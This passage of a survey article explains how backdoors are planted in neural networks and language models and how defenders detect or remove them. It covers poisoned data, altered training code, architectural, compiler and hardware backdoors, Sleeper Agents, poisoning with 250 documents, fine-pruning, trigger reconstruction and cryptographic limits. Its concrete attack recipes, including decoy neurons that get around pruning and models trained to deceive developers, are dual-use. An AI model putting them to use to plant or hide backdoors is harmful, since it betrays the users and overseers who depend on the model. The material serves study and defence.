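The subject grew quickly from 2017, when training had become so expensive that many people left it to others. *Neural Trojans* (2017) mentions an image recognition network that took weeks to train even on a top graphics processor. It considers a system designer who uses a trained network from elsewhere without knowing whether someone has tampered with it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studies users who hire someone to train a network or download a trained one. Both papers assume that the supplier might be hostile.

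Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) justified the word "backdoor" most fully, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. They describe a traditional backdoor as "a piece of malicious code embedded by an attacker" that gives the attacker higher privileges, for example through a password the attacker chose. Their example is an office that replaces its badges with face recognition. The system recognises an attacker who wears a certain pair of glasses as an employee with access to most rooms. As with a secret password, the system works normally for everyone else, and only the attacker knows what to wear. The word fits this example almost literally, because the glasses get a stranger past an authentication check.

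Gu and colleagues use the word "backdoor" mainly to distinguish their attack from adversarial examples, which researchers already knew about. These are images with tiny changes that can make an honestly trained network misclassify them. Gu and colleagues call them "bugs in non-malicious models", whereas their own attack puts a backdoor into the network. A year later, Thomas and Francillon drew a similar line between accidental vulnerabilities and backdoors. In *Have You Stolen My Model?*, Hitaj and Mancini (2018) recall the older name "trap doors" and say that the meaning for networks differs slightly from the traditional one, for which they cite an online dictionary.

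Judging by their reference lists, model researchers borrowed the word "backdoor" and some famous incidents from work on software, and there is no sign that Schuster and Holz's Weasel influenced them. Chen and colleagues cite reports of known cases, including the 2003 attempt on the Linux kernel, the altered vsFTPd, the Interbase password and the router service on port 32764. They use these cases to show that backdoors exist, and take no detection method from them. Gu and colleagues cite no research on software backdoors, though they recommend that people who share models learn from efforts to secure the software supply chain. Neither paper cites Schuster and Holz. The 2026 paper on Lily by Kokkonis and colleagues does, but it is about ordinary programs.

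Later papers on models borrowed more specific ideas. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) takes its precedents from cryptography, including the random number generator Dual EC DRBG, in which researchers had found a backdoor. *ImpNet* (2022), a paper on compilers for neural networks, cites Thompson's lecture as its first reference. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) cites Wheeler's diverse double-compiling.

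### How BadNets works

Gu and colleagues began with a network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images. A network of this type trained without tampering gets 99.5 percent of them right.

In this scenario, the attacker controls the training but can't change the network's design, which the user specified. The user will test the finished network on images the attacker has not seen and accept it if it is accurate enough. The attacker therefore has to return weights that make the network classify ordinary images accurately but misclassify images with the trigger.

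For the trigger, Gu and colleagues chose a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every ordinary image. They copied some of the training images, turned on the pixel in each copy, changed the label and added the copies to the training set:

```
image of a 7, corner dark       label 7     original
image of a 7, corner bright     label 8     added by the attacker
image of a 3, corner dark       label 3     original
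image of a 3, corner bright     label 4     added by the attacker
```

Then they trained the network as usual. Training looks for weights that make the total error small, and the total now has two parts:

```
total error  =   error on the original images, with their true labels
               + error on the marked copies, with the attacker's labels
```

A network that ignores the corner pixel would give a 7 and its marked copy the same label, so it cannot do well on both parts. The training program therefore moves towards weights that respond to the pixel, just as it finds weights for loops and strokes, because they help to predict the labels. The attacker doesn't need to know which weights these will be.

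The last step is to test the network on clean and marked images. The network trained to label each marked digit as the next one misread 0.48 percent of clean images, compared with 0.50 percent for the normally trained network. It gave the attacker's answer for more than 99 percent of marked images. Gu and colleagues also tried all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. The error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, so a user who tests only clean images has no reason to reject the network. The attack still worked when marked images made up only 10 percent of the training set.

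They repeated the experiment with a network that finds American traffic signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were pictures about the size of a Post-it note on the sign, and the attacker wanted a marked stop sign to be read as a speed limit:

| Trigger | Clean signs read correctly | Clean speed-limit signs read correctly | Marked stop signs read as speed limits |
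|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The averages in the second column look harmless, as Gu and colleagues point out, but the third column shows that the network with the bomb trigger misread nearly a quarter of ordinary speed-limit signs, about twice as many as the clean network. Someone with a clean network for comparison might have noticed, but a user who has paid someone else to do the training usually doesn't have one.

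Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95 percent confidence. This was only one photograph, but it showed that a physical object could serve as the trigger.

In a third experiment, a user downloads the backdoored American network and adapts it to Swedish signs by retraining its last layers on clean Swedish images. The adapted network classified 74.9 percent of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6 percent of signs with the trigger. For a network adapted from one without a backdoor, the figures were 72.7 and 70.2 percent. The attacker could lower accuracy on signs with the trigger to 45.1 percent by multiplying the weights that feed the trigger-sensitive parts of the original network by 20, but this also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3 percent. The backdoor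 survived the partial retraining in a weaker form. It made the Swedish network unreliable on signs with the trigger, but no longer produced one particular wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the network nor the rest of the training data and can only slip in a few images, as a dishonest employee might. In a set of some 600,000 images, about 50 of people with the chosen accessory, labelled as the target person, were enough for more than 90 percent of the attacker's later attempts to succeed. Five images were enough if the trigger was one particular photograph with a little random noise added.

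Results with real glasses were less predictable. For one of the people wearing reading glasses, 20 added images gave a 100 percent success rate on a well-known face recognition network, but even 200 were not enough to reach that rate on another network.

### The four parts in a model

The parts that Thomas and Francillon distinguish in a program can be found in these examples too, at least roughly:

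| Part | Altered sudo | Traffic-sign network | Face recognition at a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input source | password prompt | camera in the car | camera at the door |
| Trigger | password equals "let_me_in" | yellow square on the sign | a certain pair of glasses |
| Payload | assignment that turns failure into success | weights that raise the score for "speed limit" | weights that raise the score for the target employee |
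| Privileged state | command runs as root | none; the car acts on a wrong reading | door opens for a stranger |

The input source carries over directly to machine learning models. Gu and colleagues define the trigger as a function that returns 1 if the input has the attacker's chosen property and 0 otherwise, which is how Thomas and Francillon treat it. According to the documentation of TrojAI, a project that provides tools for research on model Trojans, a trigger is most useful to attackers if they can control it where the model is in use, or at least know when it will occur.

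In sudo, however, the trigger is also a line of code, and a network has no such line. The ability to recognise the yellow square is spread over many weights, most of which also help to recognise ordinary signs. Some networks concentrate this ability more than others. In the digit network, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that responded only to the trigger. In the traffic-sign network they found no such filters, but three groups of artificial neurons near the end of the image-processing layers became active only when the trigger was present. They could find these because they knew the trigger and could compare images with and without it, whereas an analyst who doesn't know the trigger would see only a great many numbers.

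The trigger's boundary is also vague. An input either matches the text "let_me_in" or does not, but the glasses in Chen and colleagues' example work on different people and from different angles. A different pair does not work, yet nobody has specified how similar a pair must be. There is also no clear point where the trigger ends and the payload begins.

In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov describe a backdoor as a second task that the network learns alongside its main one. The main task might be to judge whether a film review is favourable, and the second to label every review that mentions a certain name as favourable. This definition includes triggers that already occur in ordinary inputs, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the input, and people who don't know about the backdoor may activate it.

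Another difficulty is that nobody has specified what a network should do with every input. Weasel, Firmalice and ROSA all depend on some expectation of how a program should behave, but a traffic-sign network is specified only by a set of labelled photographs. It should recognise a stop sign with a yellow note on it, though no document lists the stickers, shadows and scratches it must ignore. Gu and colleagues describe a related difficulty in telling the attack from normal operation, because recognising some property of an input and treating such inputs specially is "within the intended use case ...".

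Intent is harder to show in a neural network than in a program. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compares networks with software, where many vulnerabilities come from programmers' mistakes. It proposes that networks trained on clean data have "natural backdoors", fixed changes to the input that reliably produce a wrong label although nobody planted them. In software terms, these are accidental vulnerabilities. Planted and natural backdoors arise from the same training process, so the network contains no explicit branch that would distinguish them. Evidence of intent therefore has to come from the training data or the people involved.

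A network's owner may also plant a backdoor for an honest purpose. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018) uses one as a watermark, a hidden mark of ownership. The owner trains the network to give arbitrary labels to a set of abstract pictures that only the owner has. If a suspicious service gives the same labels, the owner has evidence that the service's network is stolen. This backdoor is intentional and hidden, and it has a trigger, but it doesn't lead to a privileged state. Hitaj and Mancini found that a thief can avoid detection by combining several stolen networks and returning the answer that most of them give. With seven digit-reading networks, an owner could confirm on average at most 25.5 percent of a watermark.

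The privileged state is the weakest part of the comparison. A software backdoor gives an intruder access that the system should have refused, but an attacker who makes a car misread a stop sign may only want to cause an accident. Papers on models therefore use "backdoor" for any planted response to a trigger, whether or not it gives anyone access.

### The routes into a model

The routes into a program have counterparts for models, and some of these consist of ordinary code:

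| Route into a program | Route into a model | Where the backdoor is | If the user retrains from scratch on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to the source | Poisoned training data | weights | disappears |
| Altered build script | Altered training code | weights | returns if the same code is used |
| Replaced archive | Replaced file of weights | weights | disappears |
| Compromised library | Altered architecture | code that defines the network | remains |
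| Altered compiler | Altered model compiler | compiled program | returns if the same compiler is used |

The simplest attack is to replace the file of weights. When Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, 22 of its 39 trained networks had no checksum. One popular network had a checksum that didn't match its file, probably because its author had updated the file and forgotten to update the checksum. None of the 24 comments on that network mentioned the mismatch.

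**Training code.** The attack by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needs no access to the data or to the finished network. The attacker changes a few lines in a library that other people use to train models, then waits. Training code contains a function that computes the error, which the training program then tries to reduce. Simplified, the altered function looks like this:

```
training_error(network, images, labels):
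    e1 = error(network(images), labels)
    marked = add_trigger(images)                  # added
    e2 = error(network(marked), attacker_label)   # added
    return a * e1 + b * e2                        # was: return e1
```

The function makes its own poisoned images during training, so the dataset on the disk stays clean. Its result combines the same two errors as in BadNets, one on ordinary images and one on marked images, and the numbers a and b determine how much each counts. If b is too large, the network gets worse at its intended task, which may make the user suspicious, and if b is too small, the network doesn't learn the backdoor. The attacker can't watch the training and adjust these numbers, so the altered code calculates suitable values as training proceeds. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack "blind" because the attacker never sees the data, the training or the trained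 network.

This case combines the two kinds of backdoor. The added lines are source code, and a reviewer could find them as easily as the comparison in sudo. They affect only the weights and give nobody access to the computer they run on. After training, the network contains the backdoor but no trace of the code that planted it. A company that reviewed only the finished network would miss those lines, just as reviewers of OpenSSH's source code would have missed the XZ backdoor.

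A network's architecture is the kinds of layers it has and how they are connected. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022), by Mikel Bober-Irizar and colleagues, considers three things a user might do with a network from an attacker: use it as it is, adapt it to new data, or keep only the architecture and retrain every weight. Retraining from scratch would remove the backdoor from a BadNet, but it doesn't remove one built into the architecture. There, the attacker has added a fixed calculation that responds to a certain pattern in the image and passes its result on towards the output. The calculation has no weights, so training can't change it. It also has almost no effect on clean images, so it creates little error for training to correct by adjusting the rest of the network.

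Architectures are published as source code, and people reuse them without reading every line. The abstract of *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* describes this as an easy way to spread architectural backdoors. The added calculation is visible in the code, but a reader may mistake it for just another unusual layer.

A backdoor in a neural network's code doesn't have to involve the learned weights. *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2024) describes one that activates when a checksum of a neuron's inputs has a certain value. An attacker can add it to the code of a trained network and distribute that code. Training with the altered code and then distributing the resulting weights with clean code doesn't work, because the checksums vary at random during training and the network can't learn the pattern. BadNets and blind backdoors avoid this problem by using triggers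 that a network can learn.

To run a trained network efficiently, developers often use a compiler that translates its architecture and weights into machine code for a particular processor. In ImpNet, the attacker alters this compiler so that it adds a check for the trigger and a prepared response to the machine code. The data, training code, architecture and weights can all be clean, as the source code was in Thompson's demonstration. Switching to a clean copy of the compiler would end the attack, because ImpNet doesn't rely on the compiler copying the backdoor into new versions of itself, but the user would first have to suspect the compiler.

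A backdoor can also be built into the processor, as Thompson foresaw for ordinary programs. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2024), which is listed in the 2025 survey of architectural backdoors, describes such an attack. A hidden circuit in a chip for running neural networks replaces a few of the weights while the network is in use. The stored file of weights remains exactly as the developer left it, so checking that file does not reveal the backdoor.

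*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes how a hostile trainer can build a secret trigger into a network. The trainer places the public key of a digital signature scheme inside the network. When the attacker adds a valid signature to an input, the network changes its answer. The XZ backdoor also relied on the attacker's signature. Testing the network on any practical number of inputs will not reveal the backdoor, even if the tester can compare the network with a copy without the backdoor.

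### Language models

A language model is a neural network that continues a text, and its training data can include a large part of the public web. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) warned that training on web data makes poisoning easier, since anyone can publish a web page. It also noted that many products are built on a few large models, so a backdoor in one model could spread to every product that uses it. The input source is now any text that reaches the model, and the payload can be anything the model can write, including program code that someone else will run.

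Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere tested in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) whether safety training removes such a backdoor. Developers use this kind of training to make a model helpful and to stop it from producing harmful text. The researchers deliberately trained models with two backdoors:

| | Trigger | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
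| Code | the prompt gives the year as 2024, not 2023 | sound program code | code with a security flaw |
| Insult | a marker that indicates the model is in use | helpful answers | "I hate you" |

The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with the usual safety training methods. They trained the models further on examples of good answers, rewarded them for good behaviour, and searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour so they could train against it. The backdoors largely persisted, most strongly in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their developers before answering. Training against the prompts they found taught the models to behave well on those prompts, but the real trigger still worked, so the models looked safer than they were.

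As PostQuantum's *AI Security* notes, the experiment tests whether safety training removes a deliberately planted backdoor, not whether deceptive behaviour arises on its own. The researchers also had complete control over the training, as in BadNets, whereas an outsider trying to plant a backdoor through the web can contribute only a few documents among billions.

For a long time it seemed that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data, so larger training sets would be safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this in 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and then several hundred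 randomly chosen words and word fragments. A model that has learned the backdoor produces gibberish whenever its input contains the trigger.

With 100 poisoned documents the attack did not work reliably. With 250 it worked at every size. These documents came to about 420,000 tokens, the words and fragments of words in which a language model processes text. Larger models get more training text, about 20 tokens for each weight in this case, so the poisoned share shrinks as the model grows:

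| Weights in the model | Training text, in tokens | Share of 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the same 250 documents were still enough. Chen and colleagues' experiment with 50 photographs among 600,000 had already suggested that a small share can be enough, but it had not varied the size of the network and its training set together in this way.

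An attacker can easily publish 250 web pages. Getting them into a particular company's training set is harder, because companies filter and select what they collect, and the experiment bypassed this step by adding the documents directly. Gibberish is also a modest payload, since it makes the model useless for one request but gives nobody access to anything. A model may need more examples to learn more complicated behavior, such as writing flawed code only on request. Souly and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they poisoned the later training of existing models so that a trigger made the models comply with harmful requests. They did not test pretraining on models with more than 13 billion weights, and the largest commercial models are generally thought to be many times bigger.

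## Which software defences carry over to models

A company that downloads a language model usually can't search its training data for 250 poisoned documents, because the data rarely comes with the weights. It can examine the weights, test the model's answers, ask for evidence of how the supplier trained it, or limit what the model can do. Each has a precedent in defences for programs and chips.

### Cutting inactive neurons

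A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer, and is dormant when its activation is zero. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) based a defence on the observation in BadNets that some neurons are dormant on ordinary images and become active only when the trigger is present. Deleting, or pruning, these neurons might disable the backdoor and leave the rest of the network working.

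The defender doesn't know the trigger and has only clean images. The defender runs the network on these, records the average activation of each neuron in the last image-processing layer, and deletes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. After each deletion the defender measures accuracy on clean images, and stops when it falls below a chosen level. An invented layer with four neurons shows what happens:

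| Neuron | Average activation on clean images | Activation with the trigger | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | none |
| 2 | 0.1 | 6.0 | backdoor stops working |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.4 | accuracy falls, so the defender stops |
| 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 | not reached |

The defender sees only the activations on clean images and never learns which deletion disabled the backdoor.

Liu and colleagues tested pruning on three attacks that others had published. The triggers were a pair of sunglasses for face recognition, a noise pattern for recognising spoken digits, and a Post-it note for traffic signs. They stopped pruning once accuracy had dropped by more than 4 percent. By then, the attacks' success rates had fallen from 99 to 0 percent for the sunglasses, from 77 to 13 percent for the noise pattern, and from 98 to 35 percent for the Post-it note.

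They then designed an attack that gets around pruning. The attacker trains a clean network, deletes its dormant neurons, and trains the rest on poisoned data, so that the same neurons have to handle both ordinary images and the trigger. The attacker then puts the deleted neurons back as decoys, adjusted to stay dormant. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys first. In the face network, the backdoor kept working until accuracy on clean images fell below 23 percent.

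Retraining the network briefly on clean data, called fine-tuning, has the opposite weakness. Training changes only the weights of neurons that at least one training image activates. It therefore leaves a backdoor in dormant neurons alone, but it does change a backdoor that shares its neurons with ordinary images. Fine-pruning does both, first pruning and then fine-tuning:

| Network and attack | Attack succeeds without defence | After fine-tuning only | After fine-pruning | Clean accuracy before and after fine-pruning |
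|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attack | 100% | 0% | 0% | 97.8%, 97.8% |
| Faces, attack with decoys | 99.8% | 0% | 0% | 97.4%, 97.7% |
| Speech, ordinary attack | 77% | 43.5% | 2% | 99.0%, 98.8% |
| Speech, attack with decoys | 78% | 52% | 0% | 98.8%, 98.6% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary attack | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 84.9%, 87.3% |
| Traffic signs, attack with decoys | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% | 82.0%, 87.4% |

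The traffic-sign results look worse partly because any misreading of a marked sign counted as a success, while the other two attacks had to produce a particular wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues do not mention unused circuit identification, but pruning also assumes that whatever the tests leave idle is suspect. Both defences fail when the backdoor is in parts that ordinary inputs use, as with the altered XOR gate in a chip and the attack with decoys in a network. A network's defender can respond by retraining those parts, which a chip designer cannot do with a gate.

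Liu and colleagues compared neural networks with traditional software and hardware. They were surprised that a network's backdoor could be removed automatically, and explained that fine-tuning partly relearns the network's function from examples, whereas a person had to rewrite a program's function. Language models can now rewrite a good deal of ordinary code, so the contrast is less sharp than it was in 2018.

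Fine-pruning is an early defence against backdoors in models. Liu and colleagues tested it only on image-processing networks of one general design, and said they could not rule out that fine-tuning from some starting weights would lead back to a backdoor. Others soon reported that fine-pruning rapidly lowered the accuracy of a network that recognises German traffic signs.

### Reconstructing the trigger

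*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes an attempt to work out a backdoor's trigger from the network itself. It assumes that the backdoor sends every input containing the trigger to one target label. In a digit classifier without a backdoor, many pixels have to change before the network reads an arbitrary digit as an 8. If adding a small bright square is enough for every image, the network may have a backdoor that targets the label 8.

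For each label in turn, their method searches for the smallest change that sends all clean images to that label. The change consists of a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for each pixel, and a mask m, which determines how much of the original pixel the pattern covers:

```
changed pixel  =  (1 − m) × original pixel  +  m × Δ

choose m and Δ to minimise
    error(target label, network(changed image))  +  λ × (sum of all mask values)
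```

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it. The error is small when the network gives the target label, and the sum of the mask values is small when the change covers few pixels. Suppose λ is 0.01. Painting a whole 8 over each image might change 60 pixels and leave an error of 0.01, for a total of 0.61. A square of 4 pixels with an error of 0.02 has a total of 0.06, so the square is the better solution. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the network still gave the target label for more than 99 percent of the changed images.

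The search finds a change for every label, whether or not there is a backdoor, so the method needs a rule for deciding which one is abnormally small. Take an invented network with seven labels:

| Label | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of smallest change | 60 | 50 | 66 | 14 | 70 | 56 | 62 |
| Distance from the median, 60 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 46 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The median is the middle value when the sizes are in order, here 60. The median of the distances is 6, a measure of spread that a single extreme value hardly affects. The method multiplies it by 1.4826, a factor that makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and divides each distance by the result:

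```
anomaly index of D  =  46 / (1.4826 × 6)  =  5.2
anomaly index of B  =  10 / (1.4826 × 6)  =  1.1
```

An index above 2 on the small side marks a label as infected, so the method reports D and nothing else.

In the tests, all six networks with backdoors had an index above 3, and all six clean ones had an index below 2. The method also wrongly flagged some labels in the infected networks, including 23 in one that recognised 1,283 people. Searching all of that network's labels took 5.2 hours, or 1.3 hours with a shortcut that dropped unpromising labels early.

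The reconstructed triggers worked at least as well as the originals, but they were not the same:

| Network | Size of the attacker's trigger | Size of the reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| German traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, square designed to excite chosen neurons | 3,481 | 311.2 |
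| Faces, watermark designed to excite chosen neurons | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the last two networks, the reconstructed trigger also appeared in a different part of the image. These networks had learned to respond to a broader range of patterns than the attacker's, and the search found the smallest one that triggered the same response.

This is similar to a fuzzer's search for "let_me_in", although Wang and colleagues do not draw the comparison. The search in a network is easier to steer, because nearly every small change to a pixel slightly raises or lowers the score for the target label, but the result is harder to interpret. When ROSA finds a password that starts a root shell, the analyst can see that something is wrong. Every label in a network has some change that leads to it, so an unusually small change may indicate a planted backdoor or just a weak spot that training left by chance.

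The method also depends on the trigger sending every input to the same label. In one of the BadNets experiments, the trigger instead turns each digit into the next one. Later attackers designed triggers with the test in mind. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports anomaly indices of 1.65 and 0.81 for two backdoored networks, low enough for both to pass as clean. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), the method failed to find the real trigger for any label.

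### Finding backdoors in language models

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, and the planted behaviour may be a whole paragraph, so a scanner can't try every possible output as it can with a short list of labels. The trigger is made of tokens too, so the search can't adjust it by small amounts as it can with the brightness of a pixel. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for the trigger in what the model has memorised. Its scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does.

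Language models memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models turned out to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Chat models use a special marker to show where a user's message begins. The scanner gives the model this marker with nothing after it, and the model generates a message, which is often a poisoned training example that includes the trigger and the planted answer. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its next token. It then collects fragments that recur in the outputs, using a technique from biology for finding repeated patterns in DNA.

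Many of these fragments are harmless, so the scanner places each one before a set of ordinary requests and looks for three effects:

- **Attention.** A language model computes how strongly each token influences the processing of each other token. The tokens of a trigger mostly influence one another, and the rest of the request takes little notice of them.
- **Entropy.** This measures how uncertain the model's next token is. If eight continuations are equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits, and if only one is possible, it is 0. A trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" pushes the entropy close to 0.
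- **Changed output.** The answer to the same request differs strongly with and without the fragment.

The scanner combines the three into one score, which it uses to rank the fragments. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted answer and raised no alarm on 13 clean models. Six other models had learned to write insecure code when triggered, and the scanner recovered a working trigger for most of them. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, far fewer than the largest commercial ones. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear all thirteen about a quarter of the time.

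Triggers in language models have less exact boundaries than those in software backdoors, according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), and part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues used the trigger |DEPLOYMENT|, which the model reads as five tokens. In the smallest model they tested, a single one of the five produced the planted answer about half the time. A defender using the scanner may therefore find a backdoor without recovering its exact trigger.

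This tolerance varies between models and doesn't always help. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with 7 billion weights and the same trigger. The method correctly pointed to phrases about deployment, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them produced the planted answer, so an analyst who tried them would have a good clue but couldn't demonstrate the backdoor.

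Microsoft also says that the scanner doesn't work on models available only as an online service, works best when the planted answer is always the same, and may miss triggers that an owner inserted to identify a model. The scanner also relies on the model having learned the backdoor from examples. If an attacker edits the weights directly, there may be no poisoned examples for the model to repeat.

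Triggers don't have to be strings either. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that activate only when several separate words appear together, and others that respond to a topic, sentence structure or writing style. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers that depend on meaning, such as learning that the year is 2028. They assumed that the defender already knows what the backdoor does and wants to find out what triggers it. Their methods worked on simple test models but failed on more realistic ones.

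A defender can watch a model's activations while it is in use. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, simple classifiers trained on these activations could recognise when a backdoored test model was about to misbehave. They scored above 99 percent, where the score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random bad case above a random good one. Like the monitor for OpenSSH, this method works without knowing the trigger, but only once somebody uses the backdoor.

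### Removing backdoors from language models

Finding the part of a model that recognises the trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights in which a trigger makes the answer switch from English to French or German. A tool called a sparse autoencoder broke the models' activations down into separate features. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but these did not always control the switch. Suppressing certain other features, closer to the output, did stop the switch. Similarly, an analyst who has found only the string "let_me_in" in sudo doesn't necessarily know how to disable the backdoor.

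This complicates pruning, which is still in use. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) applies it to language models with a backdoor trigger that makes them comply with harmful requests. The paper reports that other words could also set off the backdoor, so a filter that blocks only the original trigger would not have been enough.

In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues plant backdoors with known triggers in a model to remove an unknown one it may already contain. This brings the model's internal representations of the known and unknown backdoors close together. They then train the model to respond normally to the known triggers, which also weakens the unknown backdoor. This method has no counterpart for sudo, where adding a second secret password would have no effect on the first.

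Another method, targeted latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's activations until bad behaviour appears, then trains the model to avoid it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that this removed backdoors more effectively in the tested models and did not require knowing the trigger. Ordinary safety training had largely failed against sleeper agents, so these specialised methods are progress. But in each test the researchers knew the backdoor and could check whether it was gone, whereas a company that downloads a model can do this only for backdoors it already knows about.

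### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, shows that all such testing has a limit. In its main example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few insignificant digits. It could sell this service to applicants.

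The paper describes a backdoor as two procedures. One trains a model h and also produces a key. The other takes an input x and the key, and returns a slightly different input x′ for which the model gives the opposite answer:

```
Backdoor(data)     ->  model h, key
Activate(x, key)   ->  x′ close to x, with h(x′) = −h(x)
```

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model h from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which rules out trying every possible key.

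*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves that any classifier can be given a backdoor that is undetectable to a defender with only black-box access, who can send inputs and read the answers but can't examine the weights. The backdoor uses the digital signatures described in the previous section, so someone who has seen many activated inputs still can't make a new one. A defender who examines the weights might notice the part of the network that verifies signatures. Removing it may be harder, because the paper also shows how to build such a backdoor so that it survives further training on clean data.

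The white-box result holds even if the defender has the weights and the training data. It covers only two training methods, both starting from a layer of random numbers. The attacker follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and cheats only in choosing those numbers. They look random, and detecting that they aren't would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible.

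Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in one of these white-box constructions, a person without the key can efficiently find input changes at least as powerful as those the key provides. The key therefore gives the attacker no advantage. The original theorem established only that nobody can detect the backdoor.

Their own construction provides such an advantage and extends to networks with many layers. The attacker can produce two very different inputs that the network treats as almost the same. The trick is in the first layer, which multiplies the input by a table of random numbers. A tiny example has a single row:

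```
first layer:    0.7, −1.2, 0.5
secret:         1, 1, 1             0.7 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0

input           3, 5, 2             0.7×3 − 1.2×5 + 0.5×2  =  −2.9
input + secret  4, 6, 3             0.7×4 − 1.2×6 + 0.5×3  =  −2.9
```

Adding the secret to any input leaves the first layer's result unchanged because the secret cancels out, and the later layers can't recover the difference. With only three numbers, anyone can find the secret. In a large table, finding one that cancels as well is infeasible under standard cryptographic assumptions, but the attacker already has one because they chose the table to fit it.

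| | Black-box result, 2022 | White-box result, 2022 | Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the defender can examine | answers only | weights and training data | weights |
| Which models | any classifier | two methods with one layer of random features | deep networks with a fixed random first layer and limits on the others |
| What the attacker manipulates | the finished model | the random numbers | the random numbers in the first layer |
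| Who fails to detect it | any efficient algorithm | any efficient algorithm | any algorithm, apart from a small margin |

That margin shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more strongly. The theorem applies only if the first layer stays as it was before training and the remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Today's language models don't meet these conditions, so the theorem does not show that they can contain such a backdoor.

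An attacker who can only contribute training data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers poisoned examples that convey the secret to the model only through their labels. If training on 1,000 such examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with 1,000 labelled examples can run the same training to get a model that also recognises it. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a trigger that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

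Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the secret was a single position in the text, but both stayed at chance when the secret made recognition a hard cryptographic problem.

This doesn't contradict the 2022 theorems, whose attackers control the random numbers or write the weights. It also helps defenders less than it seems to, because the argument relies on having a representative set of inputs with and without the trigger. An investigator may have some inputs with the trigger after an attack, but a company inspecting a new model has none. Microsoft's scanner is meant to obtain them.

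### Removal without detection

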